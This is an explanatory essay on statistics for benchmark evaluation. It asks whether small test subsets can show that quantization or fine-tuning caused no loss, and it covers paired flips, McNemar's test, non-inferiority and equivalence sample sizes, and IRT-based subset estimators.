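# Can Small Benchmark Subsets Show That a Model Change Caused No Degradation?

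## What a claim of no degradation says, and what small subsets are for

Developers use benchmarks to measure what a language model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with known answers. A scoring program usually marks each response right or wrong, and the share marked right is the model's accuracy. Developers also change models after the main training. They may store the model's weights in fewer bits so that it needs less memory and computing power to run (quantization), train it further on new examples (fine-tuning), or train it to refuse dangerous requests (safety training). They then want to know whether the change made the model worse at anything else, and they often check by rerunning only a subset, a small selection of a benchmark's items.

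Suppose a developer quantizes a model that answered 71 of 100 items correctly, finds that it still answers 71 correctly, and reports no degradation. Two important details are missing: which items the model answered correctly each time, and what the developer means by "no degradation".

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a very similar case in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. They edited Google's Gemma 4 models to stop them from repeating themselves endlessly. In the 26-billion-parameter model, they switched off three of 3,840 internal sub-networks. The model scored 81.6 percent both before and after the edit on 500 items of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 4.8. They correctly wrote that runs like this one "show no measurable shift but have limited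 precision". They also noted that their interval was wider than necessary because they had calculated it as if the two runs used unrelated items.

### Why developers test on few items

The most obvious reason to use a small subset is to save money. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of more than 4,000 GPU hours, or more than $10,000 in fees, to run a single model through HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. A laboratory can pay that once, but it is much less willing to pay it for every checkpoint saved during training, or for every prompt format and training setting it wants to compare. Polo and colleagues therefore released 100-item versions of popular benchmarks, including one of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 items.

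Researchers now use these 100-item sets to check for side effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests by rotating its internal activations. It tests several models on six of the sets at every ten degrees around a full circle, which would have taken a lot of compute with full benchmarks. The paper concludes that the method "effectively preserves benchmark accuracies", except in one small model. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses the same sets to compare many fine-tuned checkpoints. It reports error intervals with the scores and finds that some models kept their abilities while others lost part of them.

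Agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools, cost even more to evaluate. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of running one agent on a selection of benchmarks at roughly $800, and found a single run on one of them, GAIA, that cost $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and that a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. Agent benchmarks also have few tasks to begin with. The version of SWE-bench Verified in Ndzomga's data has 50, so even a full run tests fewer items than in the opening example.

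### Three things the claim can be about

The narrowest claim of "no degradation" covers only the 100 items tested. If the model got 71 right before the change and 71 after, the claim holds. Even this count is somewhat noisy, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran an unchanged Llama model a second time with the same command, and 1.3 percent of the items switched between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised that to as much as 2.8 percent. They turned off random sampling, so the switches came from tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic.

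The claim can also be about the full benchmark. If the 100 items came from MMLU, the developer is using them to infer the result on about 13,900 untested items. The tinyBenchmarks method is designed to estimate the score the model would have had on the full benchmark. Running the remaining items would let the developer measure that score directly.

Most readers of a release note want to know how the model does on the kind of task that MMLU samples, including questions nobody has written yet. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from "benchmark accuracy", which covers only the benchmark's own questions. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the chance selection of questions for the benchmark. NIST observes that two models may differ significantly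 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population", and Kübler and colleagues make the same assumption.

One result can settle the narrow claim and leave the wide one open. Suppose that quantization breaks 3 percent of all the questions in the population and repairs none, a real loss of three points. A random draw of 100 questions will still include none of the broken ones about one time in twenty, and the developer will then see identical answers and therefore identical scores. With 50 tasks, this happens about one time in five. Running every task in a 50-task agent benchmark therefore settles the question about the benchmark completely, but gives less evidence about the population than 100 MMLU items would.

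Item-sampling error arises because only some of the possible questions were tested. For a random subset of 100 questions out of 14,000, this error is almost as large for estimates about the full benchmark as for estimates about the whole population of possible questions, because the subset covers so little of either. Deliberately chosen subsets need separate treatment. No sample of MMLU-like questions, however large, is evidence about different kinds of tasks, such as long conversations.

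### Equal scores and unequal answers

The opening example gives two totals. A paired comparison uses more of the data: it puts the old and new model side by side on each item, much as a medical trial measures the same patients before and after treatment. Every item then falls into one of four cells. Here is one way for both models to reach 71:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
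| **Old model right** | 61 | 10 |
| **Old model wrong** | 10 | 19 |

Ten items went from right to wrong (harmful flips), and ten went from wrong to right (beneficial flips). The net difference, beneficial minus harmful, is zero. The discordance rate, the share of items that flipped in either direction, is 20 percent. The two scores alone don't determine these counts, because both scores would be 71 with any equal number of harmful and beneficial flips, from 0 to 29 of each.

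Compressed models routinely produce such tables. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected published item-by-item results and matched compressed models with their originals, which gave 1,707 pairings of a model and a task. Accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression in 145 of these pairings, but 128 of the 145 contained flips, and the median discordance rate across the 145 was 7.2 percent. In the most extreme case, which used 198 items from a single MMLU subject, 17.17 percent of the items went from right to wrong and 17.17 percent went from wrong to right. The count of 128 out of 145 is a more reliable finding than this case, which Singh cautions against treating as typical because an exact tie is more likely on so few items and the model was an early amateur quantization.

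*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's confidence to explain why compression, which damages the model, also corrects many answers. Compression adds a small disturbance, which mostly changes answers where the model's top two options were nearly tied. Wrong answers are overrepresented among these near-ties, so the disturbance can correct many of them.

The difference between the two models depends only on the flips, the items on which they disagree. The number of flips also determines how far to trust a net difference of zero. If 100 questions produce ten flips in each direction, another 100 could easily produce a net difference of several items either way. The usual 95 percent interval for the true difference runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about nine.

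### Testing for a change and testing for its absence

A developer might apply a significance test to the table. The standard choice is McNemar's test, from 1947, which checks whether harmful flips outnumber beneficial ones by more than chance would explain. With ten of each, it shows no sign of a change. But on a small enough subset, it will almost never show one, whatever the model change did.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) shows how easily a statistically insignificant difference can be mistaken for evidence of no degradation. The paper compares two versions of a model trained to forget certain material, one with an additional training term. Every difference on its general benchmarks lay within 1.2 standard errors, "so we read the table as capability *preserved*". But the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell by 3.7 points. The reported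 ratio of that drop to its standard error implies a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a ten-point drop would also have been within two standard errors. The paper reports the drop openly and holds its gains to the same standard, but "preserved" is a much stronger claim about HumanEval than the data support.

Testing for the absence of a loss reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing any results, the developer sets a margin, the largest loss that will count as immaterial, such as two points. The developer then tests whether the data rule out a loss that large. This is a non-inferiority test, and it is enough if the only concern is that the model got worse. An equivalence test also checks whether the data rule out a gain as large as the margin, which matters when the new model is supposed to behave like the old one. Noise now counts against the developer, because a small, noisy test can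 rule out only large losses and so is inconclusive.

In the opening example, with about twenty flips among 100 items, ruling out a two-point loss at the conventional 5 percent error level would require the new model to beat the old one by six items. A harmless change would pass this test only about one time in nine. A test's power is the probability that it reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true, and trial designers commonly aim for 80 percent. The number of items needed to reach that power depends on the margin and the discordance rate.

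### The competing answers

Researchers who work on small subsets disagree about what they are good for, partly because they have different targets in mind.

Polo and colleagues found that 100 curated items per benchmark were enough to estimate a model's score to within about 2 percent on average. On MMLU, the method also worked for models released after those used to build the subset. This is precise enough for someone who wants to know roughly how good a new model is, and it requires running far fewer items. A no-degradation claim, however, depends on the difference between two scores. Because the old and new models are closely related, a subset may well misjudge both in the same direction, in which case the errors cancel. That is a reasonable hope, but measuring the average error on single models does not test it.

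Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, are more reserved. They measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark before a subset ranks them correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With ten items, no selection method reached that rate for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Telling similar models apart often took as many as 250 items, and at that size random selection did about as well as the other methods. Ndzomga found a similar limitation for agents. Small sets of tasks kept the ranking of agents largely intact, but their predictions of the actual scores deteriorated. On this view, a tiny subset is useful for catching a model that has collapsed, but not for supporting a no-degradation claim, which usually concerns a change of a point or two.

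Singh focuses on the design of the test rather than the choice of items. Heson argues that the developer should declare a margin, compare the models item by item, and run enough items for the actual discordance rate. The number of items needed depends on the margin and that rate, so even a full benchmark can be too small. Kübler and colleagues also favor item-by-item comparison, but they built their method to detect losses, and with a large pool of items they could establish a drop of 0.3 points. Singh objects that failing to detect a loss does not show there was none, and that published claims rarely reflect this distinction. None of the 16 claims Singh audited came with a declared margin.

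Dutta and colleagues object to using accuracy itself as the measure. They compared compressed models with their originals and found accuracy within two points while up to 13.6 percent of the answers flipped. They argue that people usually offer a compressed model as a drop-in replacement, so evaluations should measure its distance from the original. Adding items would make the accuracy estimate more precise but still wouldn't measure that distance. They concede that accuracy alone might be enough when the intended use closely matches the benchmark.

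The objection to this is that a changed model can differ from the original without being worse. Kübler and colleagues point out that flips appear even when nobody has changed the model. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case. Two methods of pruning, which removes weights from a model, produced nearly the same flip rate on a set of mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. A flip rate therefore cannot replace a test of lost ability. It is still directly relevant to a promise that users will notice no difference, which matching scores of 71 are not enough to support.

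## Statistical theory: how many items a claim of no loss needs

The size of a random subset and the discordance rate almost entirely determine how much the net difference measured on the subset is likely to differ from the true one.

### The variance of a paired difference

Each item has a value $D$, which is +1 for a beneficial flip, −1 for a harmful flip and 0 if the old and new model agree. The measured net difference is the average of $D$ over the $n$ items in the subset. Let $b$ and $h$ be the rates of beneficial and harmful flips in the whole population of questions. The discordance rate is $d=b+h$, and the true net difference is $\Delta=b-h$.

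The variance of $D$ is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Squaring turns −1 into +1, so $D^2$ equals 1 on every item that flipped and 0 on the rest, and its mean is $d$. The mean of $D$ itself is $\Delta$. Averaging over $n$ independent items divides the variance by $n$, which gives the expression that Kübler and colleagues also derive:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}$$

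For small losses, the squared term has little effect on the variance. With 10 percent discordance and a true loss of two points, $d$ is 0.1 and $\Delta^2$ is only 0.0004. The standard error (the square root of the variance) is then close to $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 3.2 points on 100 items.

A developer who has only the two scores, and not the item-by-item results, has to treat the runs as independent. The variance is then the sum of the two separate variances, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies of the old and new model:

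$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}$$

If both models score 71 percent on 100 items, the independent formula gives a standard error of 6.4 points, twice the paired figure. It leaves out the covariance between the runs, which is large because both models tend to fail the same hard items. The formula would be right for two unrelated models, which would disagree on about 41 percent of the items if each scored 71 percent. If the models disagree on only 10 percent, it overstates the variance about fourfold, and a developer who relies on it needs about four times as many items for the same precision.

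In the Gemma 4 example, the independent formula gave an interval of plus or minus 4.8 points. If 10 percent of the 500 items had flipped, the paired interval would have been plus or minus 2.8 points. An interval that is too wide does not protect against a false claim of no degradation, because it leads people to put real losses down to chance, as Kübler and colleagues point out.

The examples below assume a discordance rate of 10 percent, near the 12 percent median that Singh found across published results for compressed models. Actual rates vary widely, and every count below rises in proportion to the discordance rate.

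### What McNemar's test can detect

McNemar's test, in the exact one-sided form that Kübler and colleagues use, ignores the items on which the models agree. Suppose $k$ items flipped and $H$ of those flips were harmful. If the change had no net effect, each flip was as likely to be harmful as beneficial, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that $k$ tosses would give at least $H$ harmful flips:

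$$p=\sum_{i=H}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\frac{1}{2^k}$$

Suppose a model change flips the results on ten of 100 items. If eight flips are harmful and two are beneficial, the score drops by six points, but the p-value is 56/1,024, or 0.055, so the drop is not significant at the 5 percent level. If nine are harmful and one is beneficial, the score drops by eight points and the p-value is 0.011. Eight points is therefore the smallest significant drop with ten flips.

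The test's power against a true loss $\delta$ follows from the standard error. In the normal approximation, the test reports a loss when the measured loss exceeds $z_\alpha$ standard errors. Here $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, so it is 1.645 for an error rate of 5 percent. With $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that such a variable falls below $x$, this gives

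$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{d/n}}-z_\alpha\right)$$

On 100 items with 10 percent discordance, a true two-point loss is 0.63 standard errors. The measured loss reaches significance only if it exceeds the true loss by about one standard error, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The other 84 percent of the time, the developer sees no significant change even though the model got two points worse.

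Adding up the probabilities over every possible number of flips gives the exact test a power of only about 9 percent, rather than 16 percent. The power is lower because flips come in whole numbers. With ten flips, the developer can set the error rate at 1.1 percent (by requiring at least nine harmful flips) or 5.5 percent (at least eight), and has to choose 1.1 percent to stay below 5. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version, run at a nominal 5 percent, raised false alarms only 2 percent of the time on average. They advise against it and recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For eight harmful flips out of ten, that lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.055 to 0.033.

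Statisticians call the exact test conservative because it seldom reports a loss that isn't there. This is useful when the test is meant to prove that a model got worse. But a more conservative test also misses more real losses, which unduly favors a developer who treats a non-significant result as good news.

A non-significant result on 100 items is very weak evidence against a two-point loss. Suppose a developer initially considers a two-point loss and no change equally likely. By the normal approximation, the test is non-significant 95 percent of the time if nothing changed and 84 percent of the time if the loss is real. A non-significant result should therefore lower the developer's probability of a loss only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. No choice of significance level would make the test much more informative with so few items.

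In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that language-model researchers had largely ignored power, and brought this kind of calculation into the field. They estimate power by simulation. The researcher assumes a true difference in accuracy and a rate at which the two models agree, generates thousands of artificial result tables, runs McNemar's test on each and counts how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction. Repeating this for various differences gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that the test would find 80 percent of the time. For 100 items and 10 percent discordance, it is about eight points by the normal approximation.

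Card and colleagues applied the method to GLUE, then a standard suite of language-understanding tests. On its smallest test set, with 147 items, they estimated a minimum detectable effect of 5.3 points, while papers that claimed to beat the best previous result reported an average gain of 1.7 points. On SST-2, with 1,821 items, the minimum detectable effect was 1.0 point and the average gain was 0.6. Only 46 percent of the improvements they examined came from comparisons with adequate predicted power.

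They were worried about claims of progress, where low power hides real improvements and exaggerates the ones that reach significance, because only unusually large differences do. (The 100-item example also exaggerates, since with ten flips any significant drop is at least eight points, four times the true loss.) A researcher hoping to show an improvement therefore has a reason to add items, but a developer hoping to find no degradation is more likely to get that result by testing fewer.

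Some benchmark developers now publish the smallest difference their test can detect. Khan and Kumar K S (2026) warn that the 322 items in *PolyRoute*, their test of how well models route customer-support messages in 12 languages, cannot separate the top systems if they differ by less than about four points. This figure helps users avoid treating a two-point difference as a finding, or the lack of a significant difference as proof that two systems perform alike.

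### Testing for no loss within a margin

No sample can prove that two models have exactly the same accuracy. *Trials to assess equivalence*, a methods paper for medical trials, states that "absolute equivalence can never be demonstrated". A sample can only show that the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies entirely within the margin.

For a non-inferiority test, only the lower end of the interval matters. Let $m$ be the margin and $SE$ the standard error. The new model passes if the measured net difference, minus an allowance for error, is still above $-m$:

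$$\hat\Delta-z_\alpha SE>-m$$

If the true difference is zero, the probability of passing is $\Phi(m/SE-z_\alpha)$. A developer who wants this probability to be $1-\beta$ needs a margin that is $z_\alpha+z_\beta$ standard errors wide. For 80 percent power, $\beta$ is 20 percent and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. Substituting $\sqrt{d/n}$ for the standard error and solving for $n$ gives the planning formula:

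$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

With 10 percent discordance, a two-point margin and a 5 percent error rate, the calculation is $(1.645+0.842)^2\times0.10/0.02^2$. The developer needs about 1,546 items.

On 100 items, an unchanged model would pass only 16 percent of the time, the same as the power to detect a two-point loss. The figures match because both depend on the size of two points relative to the standard error, and on 100 items two points is less than one standard error. A subset of this size cannot reliably detect a two-point loss or rule one out.

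An equivalence test also requires the upper end of the interval to stay below $+m$. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (2016) traces to Schuirmann and Westlake. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin in either direction, and the developer must reject both possibilities. With a 5 percent error rate for each test, this amounts to checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval fits between $-m$ and $+m$.

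An unchanged model can now fail in two ways, by looking too much worse or too much better. If the true difference is zero, the two failures are equally likely. A developer who accepts a 20 percent chance of failure overall must therefore hold each one to 10 percent. This replaces $z_\beta$ with $z_{\beta/2}$, which is 1.282:

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_{\beta/2})^2\,d}{m^2}$$

The same example now needs about 2,141 items. Biostatisticians use the same adjustment. *Some theory on equivalence trials* derives a sample size with $\beta/2$ for trials comparing two separate groups of patients, and Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, an online tool for planning trials, applies it to success-or-failure outcomes. For non-inferiority trials, Sealed Envelope uses plain $\beta$. These formulas contain twice the variance within one group because the groups consist of different patients. In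 a paired comparison, the discordance rate replaces that term.

Singh published planning counts described as counts for TOST, but the formula behind them uses $z_\beta$, so they are counts for non-inferiority. In one example, two 4-bit versions of the same model disagreed on 17.66 percent of a set of mathematics problems, and Singh gives 2,730 items for a two-point margin. That count is correct for ruling out a loss, but showing equivalence with 80 percent power would take about 3,781 items. With 2,730 items, two models of exactly equal accuracy would pass TOST only about 60 percent of the time. A developer who cares only about losses can use Singh's counts unchanged.

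TOST also has a minimum subset size, below which even a tie between the two scores is inconclusive. At 10 percent discordance and a margin of plus or minus two points, the minimum is 677 items. With fewer items, the 90 percent interval around a measured difference of zero extends beyond the margin.

### A detectable difference inside the margin

McNemar's test and TOST test different hypotheses, so a developer can get a positive result from both. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. The researchers built a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean and tested whether models solve them equally well in both. The comparison is between languages rather than models, but the data have the same paired form. For three kinds of puzzle, the English and Korean versions differ only in wording, which gave 900 pairs for each model. Before testing, the researchers set a margin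 of ten points in either direction.

Choi and colleagues analyzed 12 models, leaving out three that solved almost nothing. All 12 passed the paired TOST, but McNemar's test found a difference at the 5 percent level for four of them. The largest difference was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did 4.8 points better in English (p = 0.01). The McNemar tests were not corrected for the number of models, so an occasional false positive would be unsurprising. Even if the DeepSeek-V4-Flash difference is real, it is consistent with passing the TOST. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 90 percent interval runs from a little under two points to a little under eight, which excludes both zero and the ten-point equivalence margin.

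The model is worse at these puzzles in Korean, but by less than ten points. Whether that counts as equivalent depends on the margin, and with a margin of five points the same data would not have shown equivalence. Choi and colleagues took their ten-point margin from the tolerance they had allowed when setting the puzzles' difficulty levels. That margin is sensible for deciding whether translation disturbed the benchmark, but it is much less clear that a Korean user would consider a loss of five or even eight points immaterial.

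### What a smaller margin costs

Both planning formulas divide by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. The table gives the counts for 10 percent discordance, a 5 percent one-sided error rate and 80 percent power. The last column omits the small squared term in the variance.

| Margin (points) | Non-inferiority, no true difference | Equivalence (TOST), no true difference | Non-inferiority, true loss half the margin |
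|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 248 | 343 | 990 |
| 3 | 687 | 952 | 2,748 |
| 2 | 1,546 | 2,141 | 6,183 |
| 1 | 6,183 | 8,564 | 24,731 |
| 0.5 | 24,731 | 34,256 | 98,921 |

A few hundred items can support a claim that the model lost less than five points. Showing that it lost less than half a point takes more items than all of MMLU contains, even with the non-inferiority test.

The last column matters because model changes often cause a small loss. A true loss of $\delta$ reduces the margin in the formula from $m$ to $m-\delta$, so the non-inferiority test needs four times as many items when the loss is half the margin. The number of items grows without limit as the true loss approaches the margin. With a two-point margin, a developer who planned for no loss and ran 1,546 items would pass only about 34 percent of the time if the true loss were one point, even though the claim that the loss is within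 the margin would be correct.

For TOST the number of items rises less, from 2,141 to about 6,183, a little under three times as many. If the new model is truly one point worse, it has almost no chance of looking two points better, so the developer no longer has to divide the 20 percent between two kinds of failure.

The number of items needed also rises in direct proportion to the discordance rate. The two-point non-inferiority test needs 3,092 items if the change flips 20 percent of them, and 773 if it flips 5 percent. McNemar's test uses only the flipped items, but for a fixed net loss, additional flips must come in equal numbers of harmful and beneficial ones, so they add noise without adding to the difference.

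Kübler and colleagues conclude that, because only flips count, a developer could drop items that are certain never to flip without losing evidence. If half the items were dropped this way, the discordance rate and the net difference would both double, and the ratio of the difference to its standard error would stay the same. The margin would also have to double, because two points on the full set correspond to four points on the remaining half. The argument fails if some of the dropped items would in fact have flipped after this particular change, because the test would miss any damage on those items.

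### When there are few or no flips

Even a subset on which no item flips may have missed the damaged ones, as in the earlier example of a three-point loss. If a change causes a net loss of at least two points, at least 2 percent of the population must flip from right to wrong. The chance that $n$ random items include none of these is at most $0.98^n$, and to exclude the loss at 95 percent confidence this must be no more than 5 percent:

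$$n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx148.3$$

The developer therefore needs 149 items for a two-point margin. With only 100, a change that breaks 2 percent of the questions and fixes none would produce identical results about 13 percent of the time. If none of the 100 items flips, the developer can exclude only losses of about three points or more. Excluding a smaller loss with 100 items would require a visible gain in the new model's score, which a developer who expects no change cannot plan on. The minimum rises to 299 items for a one-point margin and 598 for a half-point margin.

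Standard software can hide this limit. It estimates the variance from the observed flips, so if there are none, the estimate is zero. The resulting interval has no width and seems to exclude every loss. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed items, doesn't help because there are no flips to resample. A developer who trusted such an interval on 100 items would approve a change that breaks 2 percent of the questions and fixes none 13 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. If the margin is three points and the change breaks exactly 3 percent of the questions, the error rate rises to about 19 percent, because the normal approximation also lets the model pass with a single harmful flip.

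These errors come from relying on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are approximately normal. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation on small benchmarks. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often the computed interval contained the true value. With 100 items, the 95 percent intervals for a single model's accuracy contained it 92.5 percent of the time. On small samples, intervals for paired comparisons and bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely.

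The miss rate of 7.5 percent instead of 5 is an average over models of every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, and the approximation is worst near the ends of that range. Flip rates are usually near the bottom, so Bowyer and colleagues' reluctance to name a fixed safe sample size makes particular sense for model changes. At 2 percent discordance, 400 items yield only about eight flips. For a single model's accuracy, they recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, an older method that remains reliable on small samples. For two models tested on the same items, they recommend a Bayesian analysis that keeps each item's two results paired.

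The planning formulas above rest on the same approximation. They are reasonably safe when they give large answers, since 1,546 items at 10 percent discordance should produce about 155 flips. They go wrong when the developer expects almost no flips. At a discordance rate of 0.5 percent, the non-inferiority formula gives 78 items for a two-point margin, well below the minimum of 149. The formula assumes the same 0.5 percent rate even for the harmful change the test is meant to exclude, but a change that lowers the score by two points must flip at least 2 percent of items.

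Related items carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Some benchmarks ask several questions about each passage of text, and a change that makes the model misunderstand one passage can flip several answers at once. If each passage has five questions and the correlation between their values of $D$ is 0.2, the variance rises by a factor of $1+4\times0.2=1.8$, and the number of items needed rises from 1,546 to about 2,783. A standard correction adjusts the error for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were still too narrow on small samples.

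### When the claim is only about the benchmark

So far the target has been a practically unlimited population of questions. If the developer wants to know only how the model would do on the full benchmark, every item tested also reduces the part that remains unknown. For a random subset of $n$ items from a benchmark of $N$, the variance shrinks by the finite-population correction:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

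When $n$ equals $N$, the item-sampling error is zero, and only the variation between runs of the same model remains.

For a sample of 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, the finite population correction reduces the variance by less than 1 percent. The number of items needed for the two-point non-inferiority test falls from 1,546 to about 1,393, which is still about a tenth of the benchmark. The correction is much larger on small benchmarks. With 500 items in total, a random sample of 378 is enough for a claim about all 500. With 50 tasks, where two points is a single task, the developer would have to run 49 of them.

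The correction does not apply to a claim about questions outside the benchmark. For that claim, all 500 items are only a sample, and at 10 percent discordance an unchanged model would pass the two-point non-inferiority test only 41 percent of the time.

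## How IRT-selected subsets are built, and what their scores estimate

The sample sizes above are for random subsets. The tinyBenchmarks method chooses its items deliberately and uses other models' stored results to predict how a new model would do on the rest. With 100 items, this estimates one model's score much more accurately than a random subset would, but it doesn't necessarily measure the difference between two closely related models more accurately.

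### The stored results and the IRT model

In January 2024, Polo and colleagues collected the results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The leaderboard covered six benchmarks, including MMLU, with about 29,000 items in total, and its results for every item were public. They arranged the results in a matrix, with $Y_{il}=1$ if model $l$ answered item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. They used three-quarters of the models as source models, whose results determined which items to select, and tested the method on the rest.

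The next step was to fit an item response theory (IRT) model to the matrix. Psychologists use IRT to analyze standardized exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test taker has an ability and each item has a difficulty, and the probability of a right answer depends only on the gap between them. A two-parameter model adds each item's discrimination, which determines how steeply that probability rises with ability. Polo and colleagues used a two-parameter model with several abilities:

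$$P(Y_{il}=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^\top\theta_l+\beta_i)}$$

Here $\theta_l$ is a list of model $l$'s abilities, $\alpha_i$ lists how much item $i$ depends on each of them, and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. The product $\alpha_i^\top\theta_l$ is the sum of each ability times the item's dependence on it. If this sum is 1.5 and $\beta_i$ is 0.5, the model has a 73 percent chance of answering correctly. The fitting procedure finds the abilities that best explain the matrix, so nobody has to define them in advance. Polo and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted results held back from the fit.

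### Anchor items and their weights

The fitted values $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ serve as coordinates for each item. Items that lie close together are about equally hard and depend on similar abilities, so a model should tend to do equally well on them. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups the benchmark's items into as many clusters as the developer wants items in the subset. The item nearest the center of each cluster becomes its anchor item. The anchor's weight $w_i$ is the share of the benchmark's items in that cluster. For MMLU, Polo and colleagues adjusted the weights so that each of its 57 subjects counts equally.

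The simplest estimate of the full score is the weighted share of anchors that the model gets right, $\hat A=\sum w_iY_i$. With 100 anchors for MMLU, each represents about 140 items on average.

### Predicting the untested items

The anchor score makes no use of what the IRT model implies about the other 13,900 items. The p-IRT estimator does. It keeps the item parameters fixed and finds the abilities that best explain the new model's answers on the tested items. The formula above then gives a predicted probability $\hat p_i$ of a right answer for every untested item. With $N$ items in the full benchmark, the estimate is

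$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{tested}}Y_i+\sum_{\text{untested}}\hat p_i\right)$$

A 100-item subset covers only 0.7 percent of MMLU, so almost the whole estimate consists of predictions. If the IRT model describes the new model poorly, the predictions will be biased, and testing a few more items will not remove the bias. The anchor score, by contrast, has little bias but is noisy when there are few anchors.

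The gp-IRT estimator is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat G=\lambda\hat A+(1-\lambda)\hat P,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\hat b^2}{\hat\sigma^2/(4n)+\hat b^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of anchors, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of right-or-wrong results within a model, averaged over the source models. To estimate the bias $\hat b$, Polo and colleagues fitted the IRT model to some of the source models, used it to predict the scores of the others on unseen items, and averaged the absolute errors. The 4 is a default rather than an estimate, and it amounts to assuming that anchors have half the standard error of randomly chosen items.

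Suppose a model has an anchor score of 70 percent and a p-IRT estimate of 66 percent from 100 anchors, with $\hat\sigma^2=0.20$ and $\hat b=0.02$. The first term in the denominator is $0.20/(4\times100)=0.0005$, and $\hat b^2$ is 0.0004. This makes $\lambda$ equal to $0.0004/0.0009$, or about 0.44, and the blended estimate $0.44\times70+0.56\times66$, or about 67.8 percent. With 400 anchors, $\lambda$ would rise to 0.76 and the estimate to 69.0 percent, because the anchor score would be less noisy.

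### How accurate the estimates were in 2024

With 100 items, the average error was about 2 points, and large errors were rare. On MMLU, the error of gp-IRT stayed below 4 points for all but one of 99 test models, and the exception was an extremely weak model. Random selection needed more than 400 MMLU items to do as well. In the documentation for the released subsets, Polo and colleagues report an average MMLU error of 2.4 points for the anchor score alone and 1.6 for both p-IRT and gp-IRT. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, p-IRT did worse than the anchors alone (2.9 points against 2.2), and gp-IRT did best, at 2.0. These figures probably understate the error a little, because Polo and colleagues built five versions of each subset and released the one that did best on the test models.

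The average MMLU error was 1.9 points for models newer than the source models, released in the three weeks up to mid-January 2024. Extending the test period to three months made little difference. A harder test used 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology or finance. Errors rose only slightly with anchors chosen by IRT, but much more with anchors chosen by clustering the raw right-or-wrong patterns, an adaptation of the earlier Anchor Points method.

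Polo and colleagues argue that these savings let developers evaluate more often when fine-tuning models or trying out prompts. Their best evidence for this use comes from the specialized models, since fine-tuning had given those models unusual strengths and weaknesses. They mainly warn about distribution shift, because new models may behave differently from the source models. They expect larger errors for models that "fail on simple questions while answering complicated ones correctly", and they recommend choosing new items and refitting the IRT model from time to time as models improve. Applying the 2024 parameters to a late-2026 model is therefore a large extrapolation.

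### Two later methods

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) reduced the same six benchmarks to 858 items in total, using results from more than 5,000 models. Kipnis and colleagues doubt that the IRT model behind tinyBenchmarks fits well, because it uses 15 abilities and therefore has 16 parameters per item, which Polo and colleagues estimated from only about 300 source models. Kipnis and colleagues used one ability per benchmark.

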